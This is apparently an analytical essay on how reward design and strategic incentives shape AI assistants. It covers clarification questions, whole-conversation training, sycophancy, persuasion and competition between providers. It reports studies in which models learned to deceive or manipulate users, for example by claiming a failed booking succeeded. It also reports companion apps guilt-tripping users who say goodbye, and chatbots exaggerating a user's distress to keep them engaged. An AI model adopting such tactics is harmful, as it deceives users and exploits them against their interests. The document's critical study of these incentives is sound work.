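Each question adds 0.15 to $R$ and subtracts 0.1 through $U$, a net gain of 0.05. Since the value of information is never negative, another question raises $R$ whatever the user has said so far, so the assistant asks all three.

With three replies, the majority always decides the answer. Two replies of "B" and one of "A" leave the same belief as a single "B", which was already enough to favour B. The majority is right with probability

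$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.729+0.243=0.972,$$

so the user gets 0.972 − 0.3 = 0.672.

| Questions asked | Probability of a right answer | User's $U$ | Assistant's $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.718 | 1.018 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.672 | 1.122 |

The user loss is 0.128. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see it rise from 90% to 97.2% and conclude that the assistant had improved. Rewarding only correct answers, without a penalty for the user's effort, would also lead the assistant to ask all three questions. Rewarding only the immediate result of the first message leads the assistant to make the opposite mistake of answering A at once, and the user loses 0.2.

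Without a limit on questions, the assistant would never answer, because whenever it is about to stop, one more question would add at least 0.05 to $R$. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, make a similar point about an assistant rewarded for the quality of its final answer. Each reply makes a right answer more likely, so the assistant could keep asking forever. To prevent this, they multiply the reward by $\gamma^n$. In the example, $\gamma=0.9$ gives 0.6, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.71 for zero to three questions, so the assistant asks once. With $\gamma=0.98$, three questions score highest again, so the penalty has to reflect how much users mind being asked.

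Users who leave can also stop the questions. Suppose the user leaves with probability $q$ after each question, in which case they get no answer and the assistant gets no bonus for that question. If the assistant is practically certain of the goal, answering now is worth 1. Asking once more and then answering is worth

$$(1-q)(1+0.15)-0.1,$$

which is more than 1 if $q$ is below about 4.3%. With users this patient, the same comparison favours another question after every reply, and the assistant never answers. With less patient users it answers once it is sure enough.

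### Training on whole conversations

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models tend to answer vague requests immediately because developers usually reward one reply at a time. Replies that each earn a high reward don't necessarily make a good conversation.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply writes the code straight away, but also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The other asks what the user needs. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the code. An automatic test gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the evaluation included the next two or three rounds.

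To calculate such a score, CollabLLM continues the conversation from each candidate reply. A language model that knows the user's goal $\theta$ writes the user's messages, the assistant writes its own, and the score is the average over the sampled continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a\mid h,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation},\theta)\mid h,a\big].$$

Wu and colleagues call this the multiturn-aware reward. $R^*$ is the sum of a score for how well the result matches the goal, a penalty of up to 1 for the length of the conversation, and a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. To save computation, they stop the simulation after a fixed number of rounds. They found that looking two rounds ahead was a good compromise between performance and computation.

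The engagement score is a little like the 0.15 bonus. It belongs in $U$ if users value engagement for its own sake. It gives the assistant a reason to ask even questions that raise the score without helping the user.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid comparing candidates at each turn. They simulate complete conversations in advance, give each one a single reward $r$, and train the assistant to maximise

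$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r\sum_t \log \pi_A(a_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

where the average is over the stored conversations. Every assistant message in a conversation gets the same credit. If a conversation includes one useful question and one pointless one and ends well, training makes both more likely. The difference emerges only over many conversations, because pointless questions appear about as often in the bad ones.

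The third approach is the reduction to one-step problems described earlier. To estimate $Q^\pi$, Jiang and colleagues label each logged message with the return that followed it, and train a model to predict these labels. In the clarification example without the bonus, the question gets a label of 0.9 if the assistant goes on to answer correctly and −0.1 if it doesn't. The average is

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times(-0.1)=0.8,$$

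which is the true value of asking. The developer then trains the assistant on these predictions, deploys it, collects fresh conversations and repeats.

This method requires no simulated user during training, but each cycle may take days or weeks of real use. Jiang and colleagues report that it did better than the single-turn and multi-turn methods they compared it with in six simulated negotiations between language models.

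The proof that the assistant improves applies to whatever reward the developer chose. One suggested reward is whether the customer makes a purchase. Under that reward, an assistant that sells more counts as improved even if the customers would have been better off not buying.

### What this training has achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users. They compared the trained model with the untrained model and with a version prompted to ask clarifying questions. The table gives the results for the version that continued to simulate conversations during training.

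| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Compared with the prompted model, these are gains of 1.8, 2 and 4 points, and the assistant also wrote less. Its interactivity scores rose more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but the training reward included interactivity, so this rise is weaker evidence that users benefited.

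The model trained on coding tasks also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, the trained model is better only when more than about a third of all questions are ambiguous.

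The results were more encouraging in the study with people, in which 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants who used it spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted model, which some found repetitive. CollabLLM users rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average.

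This is decent evidence that training on whole conversations can raise $U$, since people got documents they liked better in less time. But the writers rated their own documents, and because everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, the experiment couldn't show whether more questions would have made people leave.

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a reward between turns. They built eight simulated tasks, including travel planning and guessing what the user is thinking of. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, which samples several conversations for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group average.

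Suppose the assistant asks two useful questions and then guesses correctly, earning rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Qian and colleagues considered four ways to assign these rewards to the individual messages.

| Scheme | First question | Second question | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rewards unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give every turn the same amount | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Add discounted future rewards ($\gamma=0.9$) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
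| Rescale rewards to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first scheme made training collapse quickly because it gave no credit to questions that made later success possible. The choice among the other three mattered less than how the method scored the whole conversation. A plain sum gives this conversation 1, while a discounted sum gives it 0.81 because the success came on the third turn.

With equal credit for each turn, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the tasks after training with discounted scores and 0.508 after training with undiscounted sums. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.527 with discounting and 0.466 without it. Conversations could run to 16 turns with no separate penalty for length, so the undiscounted sum gave a success at the end the same reward as one at the start. Discounting lowers the reward for later successes, which brings it closer to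 $U$.

The tasks don't all reward the same kind of help. In one, the assistant earns its reward by changing a simulated user's opinion, which may or may not be good for the user.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that trains the assistant to predict the user's reply to a draft before showing it. The assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit its latest draft. If it predicts that the user will be dissatisfied with a draft, it revises it, up to three times. During training, a simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, so the assistant can compare its predictions with those replies.

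The reward is the task score minus 0.01 times a measure of effort, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers the number of turns and the length of the messages. The penalty for the longest possible conversation is therefore equal to only one percentage point of task success, far less than the 0.1 penalty for a single question in the clarification example.

After training with this method, Qwen3-8B solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% after ordinary GRPO training. It also used fewer visible turns and about a quarter as many visible tokens, so both parts of $U$ appear to have improved. However, the simulated user had the reference answer, and the conversation ended as soon as the assistant showed it. Someone who needs help usually can't recognise the right answer so reliably.

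The results for the other tasks are harder to interpret. The share of unit tests passed rose from 48.9% to 51.1%, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 3 points. On writing, the score rose from 17.9 to 19.1 out of 100, but the average number of visible turns also rose, from 1 to 4.9. The writer therefore gains only if each additional turn reduces their utility by less than about 0.3 points on the same scale.

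Zeng and colleagues also compared versions of their method with and without training on the user's replies. Under the same reward, this training reduced the number of user replies by 8% on coding and 17% on writing, and raised task scores. It seems to have helped the assistant fix some problems before the user had to point them out.

Removing the effort penalty raised scores slightly further, but every writing conversation then ran to the six-turn limit. Encouraging the assistant to vary its actions made it ask more questions and lowered its scores on all three tasks. These experiments used only simulated users, and a later section considers how closely these resemble real ones.

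### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Suppose the assistant can plan for a fixed maximum number of questions and then has to answer. A longer horizon helps it get more of its reward, but with the 0.15 bonus for each question, it helps the user only up to a point.

| Maximum questions | $U$ if the reward is $U$ | $U$ with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
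| 3 | 0.800 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.491 |
| 10 | 0.800 | about 0 |

The first question benefits the user under both rewards. After that, a longer horizon changes nothing if the reward is $U$, but with the bonus the assistant asks more and more unnecessary questions. After ten questions, the assistant is almost certain to be right, but the user's effort in answering them has cancelled out the value of the right answer.

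In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models using feedback from simulated users as the reward, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking services. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behavior. For example, a model could claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

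The models learned this even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and they behaved appropriately with the others. Averaging feedback over many users offers little protection, because a policy can depend on the history. Suppose 98% of users rate an honest reply at 0.8 and a manipulative one at 0.3, while the other 2% rate them 0.5 and 0.9. An assistant that treats everyone alike gets its highest average rating, 0.794, by being honest. An assistant that can recognise the 2% from their messages gets 0.802 by manipulating only them. This difference is small, and a developer who inspects a random sample of conversations will see few bad ones.

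Williams, Carroll and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. The kinds of manipulation that worked depended on the simulated users, so the experiments show that training with them can produce manipulation, but not how often it would occur with real people.

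OpenAI soon had a less extreme case with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

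The automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and released the update anyway. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear from the account how much the ratings alone contributed. The account does show that users' ratings and an approval test based on users' reactions can miss the same problems.

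Rewarding continued use raises a different problem, because an assistant can keep people in a conversation after they have decided to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model chat with each app for four exchanges and then send a farewell, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate was lowest for Chai (13.5%) and highest for PolyBuzz (59%). The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative responses.

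In a later experiment on these tactics, 1,161 people each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it instead said there was one more thing it wanted to say before they left, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The four other tactics also kept people longer, with averages between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

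Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a second experiment, which varied the length of the earlier conversation, the hint raised curiosity but did not significantly change expected enjoyment. In a sample of conversations from the first experiment where people kept writing after a manipulative farewell, about three quarters restated that they wanted to leave. A reward based on the number of messages or minutes would increase even as people repeated that they wanted to go.

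A longer-term measure would remove only some of these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people one of the farewells from a fictional app and asked them to rate their intention to stop using it on a 100-point scale. The score was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the companion refused to let the user go, and 70 after it pleaded that it needed the user. It was 43 after the hint about one more thing, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. If people act as they said they would, a company that trained its companion on renewals would teach it to avoid refusing to let users go and pleading with them, but would have no reason to remove the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

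The audit doesn't show why the apps respond this way. Developers may have trained the models on engagement or written the behaviour into the prompts, or the models may have imitated romantic dialogue in their training data. The experiments establish that these messages prolong conversations, so a reward for longer conversations would favour them. The user loses only a minute or two per goodbye, but the total could grow for someone who talks to a companion every day.

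### The person who asks and the person affected

So far the person giving the feedback has also been the one who benefits or suffers from the advice. In medicine, they are often different people. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, compares the problem a patient needs to solve with the problem that chatbot training solves. The patient needs the treatment policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_P(T,X)],$$

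where $T$ is the treatment, $X$ describes the patient and $U_P$ is the patient's utility. For a cholesterol drug such as a statin, $U_P$ depends on whether the patient later has a heart attack, on any side effects, and on how much the patient minds each of these. The developer instead trains for

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[S(A,Q)]-\lambda\,d(\pi_A,\hat{\pi}),$$

where $S$ is the asker's satisfaction with answer $A$ to question $Q$. The second term penalises distance from $\hat{\pi}$, a model that imitates human text.

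This penalty can reduce the harm from a bad reward. Suppose that in the clarification example, the assistant initially asks one question in 90% of conversations and three in the other 10%. We then train it with the 0.15 bonus and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far its probabilities move from where they started. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(R/\lambda)$ and rescales. With $\lambda=0.1$, the assistant asks three questions 38% of the time and the user's expected utility is 0.751. With $\lambda=0.05$, it asks three questions 78% of the time and the user's expected utility is 0.701. But the penalty can't improve on the original model's judgement. If doctors usually prescribe statins on cholesterol levels alone, a model that imitates them will do the same, whatever happens to the patients.

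Weisenthal emphasises that $S$ can change with the asker even when a treatment's effects on a given patient stay the same. Suppose a patient's expected utility is 0.80 with a statin and 0.75 without. The doctor would be most satisfied if the assistant recommended the statin, and a reviewer at the patient's insurer would be most satisfied if it recommended against it. An assistant that maximises satisfaction gives each of them the recommendation they prefer, and the patient loses 0.05 in expected utility if the answer given to the reviewer determines the treatment. Weisenthal cites research in which a model's medical recommendations depended on whether a clinician or an insurance agent was asking.

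Different answers aren't always a sign of this problem, because the asker's role may carry information about the patient. For example, doctors may ask mostly about difficult cases. The argument applies when the assistant has the same facts about the patient and still changes its recommendation.

The gap would remain even if satisfaction perfectly measured the asker's utility. If the insurer's reviewer is the user, an assistant with $R=U$ serves the reviewer, and the patient's utility enters the model only if the reviewer cares about it.

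Replacing $S$ with $U_P$ is difficult mainly because of how developers would have to collect the data. They can vary a chatbot's answers and record satisfaction within minutes. To run a similar experiment on a treatment such as statins, they would have to assign it at random and follow patients for years, which ethics boards allow only in supervised trials. Developers could use medical records instead, but these support the same conclusions only if they include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which developers can't verify from the records alone.

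## When user and assistant both act strategically

An assistant trained on the wrong reward does less damage if the user allows for the assistant's bias. Someone who knows that an assistant earns commission can give its recommendations less weight, and a developer who expects this can change how the assistant recommends. The conversation is then a game between parties with different utilities, and the user has to work out how much of each message to believe.

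### Why only vague advice is credible

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a simple version of this game in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One party knows something that the other needs and can say anything without penalty. The listener can't check the message, and the speaker's promises aren't binding. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much cloud storage to buy. The right amount, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 terabyte, and only the assistant knows it. A user who buys $d$ terabytes loses $(d-\theta)^2$. The assistant's developer sells the storage, so the assistant's loss, $(d-\theta-0.1)^2$, is smallest when the user buys 0.1 terabytes more than they need.

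If the user believed exact figures, the assistant would add 0.1 to each one. A user who knew this would subtract 0.1, the assistant would then add 0.2, and so on, so the user can't rely on any exact figure.

The assistant can still credibly convey some information with two vague messages. Suppose it says only whether the user needs more or less than 0.3 terabytes, and the user buys the average amount for that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When $\theta$ is exactly 0.3, the assistant would like the user to buy 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers 0.15 when $\theta$ is below 0.3 and 0.65 when $\theta$ is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. Exaggerating would add half a terabyte to the purchase, which is more than the assistant wants.

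In this example, $N$ different messages can be credible only if $2N(N-1)b<1$, where $b$ is the assistant's bias. A bias of 0.1 allows two messages, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or above, the assistant can't tell the user anything. There is also always an equilibrium in which the user ignores the assistant and the assistant says whatever it likes. (An equilibrium is a set of policies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own.)

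This hurts the assistant too. The user's expected loss is 0.083 without advice, 0.031 with two messages and 0 with exact advice. The assistant's expected loss is 0.01 higher in each case, so it would also do best if it could commit to telling the truth.

### Persuasion by a fixed rule

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) models a sender who commits to a rule for choosing messages before learning the facts, and a receiver who knows the rule.

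Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and has to report the result. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation reveals the truth.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It implicates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty, despite knowing how the investigation works.

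The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Always acquitting would give the right verdict 70% of the time. Following the investigation also gives the right verdict 70% of the time, for the 30% of defendants who are guilty and the 40% whom it clears.

Without commitment, the prosecutor would report guilt regardless of the evidence, and the judge would ignore the report. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that current language models fit the commitment assumption. Developers train a model at great expense and release it with fixed weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and the model keeps little memory between sessions. These fixed weights correspond to the prosecutor's rule.

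Fixed weights may stop an assistant from changing its rule mid-conversation, but the theory also requires the user to know the rule. A judge who didn't know that the investigation implicates three in seven innocent people couldn't work out what its reports mean. Collina and colleagues reply that users learn the rule indirectly, from which product they are using and how it has answered them and others. That seems reasonable for common behaviour, but less so for rare behaviour or for advice that users can't check afterwards. Developers can also change the rule by updating the model, as OpenAI did twice within days when it released and then withdrew the agreeable version of GPT-4o. Collina and colleagues accept that cheap talk may become the better model as AI agents retain more between sessions.

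### A chatbot that exaggerates how bad the user feels

Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, apply the same theory to emotional support chatbots. The user is in a bad state and needs support with probability $p$, and is otherwise in a good state. The chatbot knows which and tells the user either "bad" or "good", truthfully or not. The user then keeps talking or leaves, with these payoffs:

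| | User keeps talking | User leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad state | $1-x$ | 0 |
| Good state | 0 | $x$ |

The chatbot gets a payoff of 1 whenever the user keeps talking, and the user keeps talking if they believe the probability of a bad state is at least $x$. The interesting case is when the prior probability $p$ is less than $x$, so the user would leave if the chatbot said nothing.

The chatbot's best rule is to say "bad" to everyone in a bad state, and to users in a good state with probability

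$$\tau=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $x=0.6$, $\tau$ is 2/7.

| Chatbot's rule | Users who keep talking | User's expected $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0% | 0.42 |
| Always tell the truth | 30% | 0.54 |
| Say "bad" to 2/7 of users in a good state | 50% | 0.42 |
| Always say "bad", and users believe it | 100% | 0.12 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception increases engagement without reducing the user's payoff, which is true compared with silence. They also say that a chatbot that always told the truth would get no engagement, but a user who trusted it would keep talking after hearing "bad" and gain 0.12. Since telling the truth is the best policy for the user, the user loss from deception is 0.12, the most that the chatbot's knowledge could have been worth to the user.

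Even the comparison with silence depends on strong assumptions, including that the user knows how often the chatbot lies. If users believe every message, the chatbot does best by always saying "bad", and $U$ falls to 0.12.

The user and the chatbot also have to agree on $p$. If the user believes $p$ is 0.4 when it is really 0.3, the chatbot can lie to four in nine users in a good state, and $U$ falls to about 0.35. People who seek out a support chatbot may well overestimate how much they need it, though the paper includes no data on this.

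The payoffs also leave out any effect of the message itself. If being wrongly told that they are in a bad state lowers a person's utility by $c$, the average user loses a further $0.2c$. For any positive $c$, this leaves the average user worse off than with the silent chatbot.

In an extension, users judge their own state correctly with probability $\alpha$. The chatbot now has to convince even those who feel fine, so Pahuja and colleagues multiply $\tau$ by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.8$, $\tau$ falls to 1/14 and 35% of users keep talking. The paper's formula for engagement gives 12.5%, which can't be right, because the 30% in a bad state always hear "bad" and stay.

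This is not the chatbot's best rule either. If it said "bad" to everyone, the message would carry no information, but the 38% of users who felt bad would keep talking anyway. The best rule keeps about 39% of users talking and gives $U = 0.432$, which is what users would get by relying on their own feelings. So users' self-knowledge does limit the chatbot in this example, as the paper argues, but less than the paper's formula implies.

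The model also assumes that people stay only if they think staying is at least as good as leaving. Many participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept replying to a companion app while repeating that they wanted to go. If users behave like that, an engagement-seeking chatbot can do more harm than this model allows.

### How much a user can gain from one biased assistant

When there are only two options and the assistant always prefers the same one, a user who wouldn't choose it unprompted gains nothing from advice like the prosecutor's. With many questions at once, the user may gain a little. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user who makes $n$ yes-or-no guesses and scores a point for each correct one. The assistant knows all the answers but wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible.

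Suppose a user is considering ten apps, each worth installing with probability 0.3, and the assistant wants the user to install as many as possible. Without advice, the user installs none and is right about 7 of them on average. Let $U_0$ be this score. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any message rule that is best for the assistant,

$$U\le\frac{n+U_0}{2},$$

which is 8.5 here. Since $U_0$ is always at least $n/2$, the assistant can improve the user's score by at most 50%.

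The proof starts from a trade-off: the more installations the assistant gets, the fewer correct decisions the user can make. Each app scores one point if the user's decision is correct and another if the user installs it. The total is at most 2 for a good app and 1 for a bad one, so the expected total for all ten apps is at most 13.

The assistant can guarantee itself some installations by showing the user two lists, the true list of good apps and a fake one drawn at random from the same prior, without saying which is which. Every app on either list has at least an even chance of being good, so the user, who is assumed to break ties in the assistant's favor, installs it. Each app appears on at least one list with probability $1-0.7^2=0.51$, so the assistant gets at least 5.1 installations. The user can therefore make at most 13 − 5.1 = 7.9 correct decisions. The general bound of 8.5 is looser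 because it has to hold for every prior.

If the quality of one app reveals nothing about the others, the user gains nothing and stays at 7. If the answers are nearly independent, with every combination at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the user gains at most 0.5 points on ten questions. But related questions can help the user. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six questions in which the score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%.

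All these results are upper limits on how much a biased assistant can help the user. The only lower limit is $U_0$, the utility the user could get by ignoring the assistant. Even this limit holds only if the user has the right prior and knows the assistant's rule.

### Competition between misaligned assistants

With several assistants, the user may do much better. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user makes a decision $d$ whose result depends on facts $y$ that nobody observes directly. Both sides have relevant information. A doctor might know the patient's symptoms, $x_A$, while the assistants know the medical literature, $x_B$. Everyone agrees on the prior probabilities of $x_A$, $x_B$ and $y$.

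Each of $k$ providers commits its assistant to a conversation rule, which gives the probability of each reply given $x_B$ and that assistant's conversation with the user so far. The user sees all the rules and chooses how to question the assistants, for example by asking them all the same question or asking one to criticize another's answer. After a fixed number of rounds the user makes the decision. Each provider $i$ has its own utility $R_i(d,y)$, and the providers choose their rules in equilibrium with one another.

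The central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities is close to the user's. Formally, there must be weights $w_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_iR_i(d,y)+c-U(d,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } d \text{ and } y.$$

The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the providers' utilities. No single provider's utility has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

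In their example, drug companies build or sponsor the models that doctors consult. Each company cares about the patient but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are three companies, and each gains 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug.

| Prescription | Doctor's utility | Company A | Company B | Company C | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
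| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Companies B and C would each choose their own drug even though drug A is best. But the companies' average utility is always exactly 0.1 above the doctor's, so the condition holds with equal weights, $c=-0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0$.

To see why this helps the doctor, suppose the companies are in equilibrium. If any one of them switched to a model that tells the doctor everything, the doctor would make the best decision. No company would gain by switching, so each does at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the doctor always made the best decision. The same is true of the average of their utilities. That average equals the doctor's utility plus a constant, so the doctor must also be doing as well as possible. If the equality is only approximate, the doctor can lose up to $2\varepsilon$.

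### A bias that every provider shares

The example works because every option on the list benefits one of the companies. Now suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Half of the patients are slightly better off without a drug (0.65 compared with 0.60), and the other half are better off with one (0.65 compared with 0.55). The three drugs are equally good, and the doctor divides prescriptions evenly among them.

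A doctor who can't tell the two kinds of patient apart prescribes a drug to everyone, which gives patients an average utility of 0.625. Each company's utility is that 0.625 plus 0.1 from its third of the prescriptions, or 0.725. If one company's model revealed who needed no drug, patients would average 0.65, but drug sales would halve and the company would get 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70. So all three companies withhold this information in equilibrium, and patients lose 0.025 on average. With equal weights, $\varepsilon$ is now 0.05, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.1.

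Real providers share some interests of this kind. For example, they may all gain if people use chatbots more, and no weighted average of their utilities would remove that bias.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's utility but miss at random. Averaging the models cancels out independent errors, but slowly. With ten possible decisions and ten possible states of the world, their bound requires 415 models to be 95% sure that the simple average is within 0.1 of the user's utility everywhere, and about 1,660 to be within 0.05. A different weighting of the models might need far fewer, but the errors must still be independent, which is doubtful when developers train on similar data with similar methods.

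### What the three theorems require

The drug company argument assumed that one honest assistant could lead the user to the best decision. It is the first of three main results, which differ in what they assume about the user.

| What the user does | Further assumption | User's shortfall in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every assistant and decides optimally | One perfectly aligned assistant could reveal the best decision | At most $2\varepsilon$ |
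| Reports their beliefs honestly and makes noisy choices | The two sides' information overlaps enough | At most $2\varepsilon$, plus terms for estimation error and noise |
| Tests every assistant and then uses only the best one | None about the information | At most $2\varepsilon$ |

The first two results compare the user with someone who has all the information. The third compares the user with someone who has a perfectly aligned assistant. That person may do less well than someone with all the information if the conversation is too short to convey everything.

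In the second result, the user tells each assistant in every round how good they currently think each option is, and then makes a noisy choice by quantal response. The user doesn't need to learn the best decision exactly, but the two sides' information must be what economists call substitutes, meaning that each side's information is less useful if you already know the other's. This condition fails if, say, only the doctor knows about an allergy and only the assistant knows what a drug contains, because neither fact is useful without the other.

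The guarantee is also too weak to be useful for real conversations. Even with only two options and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula doesn't guarantee the user positive utility until the conversation has lasted more than $10^{16}$ rounds. Users could do much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

The third result seems closest to practice, because many people and employers choose one provider and stay with it. The result holds because any provider can get chosen by offering the most helpful conversation rule. In the model, providers care only about the user's decisions, not about being chosen. A fixed fee for the chosen provider would strengthen the result, since it would give the others another reason to offer a better rule. However, the user has to test every assistant well enough to know how useful it would be on average, including in rare cases.

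### Testing the condition and the equilibria

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of misaligned models come closer to a person's views than any single model does. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an ordinary person, and 100 rewordings of its prompt stood in for misaligned assistants. The best weighted combination had 52% less squared error than the best single assistant. In a similar test with people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. The choice of weights matters, because a simple average did worse than the best single assistant on the films.

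They also compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual Americans. The best combination of models with non-negative weights again came closer to the people's answers than any single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

These results support the idea that a combination of assistants can be better aligned than its members. But the theorems require the error to be small for every decision and state, while the tests measure the average squared error. A set of assistants could do well on average and still share a bias in the cases that matter most. Rewordings of a single prompt also represent random mistakes better than companies with different commercial interests.

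To study the equilibria, Collina and colleagues simulated a small version of the game in which the user tests all the assistants and picks one. They used up to six assistants, each limited to one message. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and sometimes equalled it, so the bound can't be improved in general. In most of the cases they considered, adding a second assistant was enough to help the user significantly.

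Larger games are much harder to solve. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Hossain and colleagues showing that, with several senders, even finding one sender's best reply is computationally hard in general. If providers can't find their best replies, they may never reach an equilibrium, and the theorems' guarantees for the user then don't apply. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they assume the user forms beliefs and uses the assistants optimally. They call for methods whose guarantees don't depend on such unrealistic calculations. Their model also has only one kind of user, and they leave open whether the same set of assistants could serve people with different utilities.

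### Teaching a model to reason about the game

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write out a small game before it replies, whereas the models so far describe what strategic assistants would do. In this game, the user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the assistant can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a follow-up question.

In the paper's example, a vague question followed by a direct answer gives each side a payoff of 1, and neither can do better by changing only their own move. If the assistant asks for clarification instead, its payoff temporarily falls to 0, but the user now has a reason to give details. The assistant can then answer and add a follow-up question, which gives each side a payoff of 3.

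In this game, the user's best move depends on what the assistant will do. A vague question is better for the user if the assistant will answer directly (a payoff of 1 rather than 0), and a detailed one is better if it will ask for clarification (2 rather than 1). Zhu and colleagues call the game a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player has a move that is best whatever the other does.

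Before each reply, GTAlign writes a short analysis, a table of payoffs for all six combinations, and an argument for the best action. During training, a separate score $U$ measures the user's welfare, with half the weight on the quality of the answer and half on length and delay. Another score, $R$, stands for the assistant's welfare. It gives 40% of its weight to quality, 20% to length, and the other 40% to whether the model used the required format and reasoned properly about its table. The reward is

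$$\sqrt{U\times R}.$$

The reward is 0.3 when $U$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 0.1, and 0.5 when both are 0.5. The simple average is 0.5 in both cases, so this reward, unlike the average, is higher when the two values are balanced.

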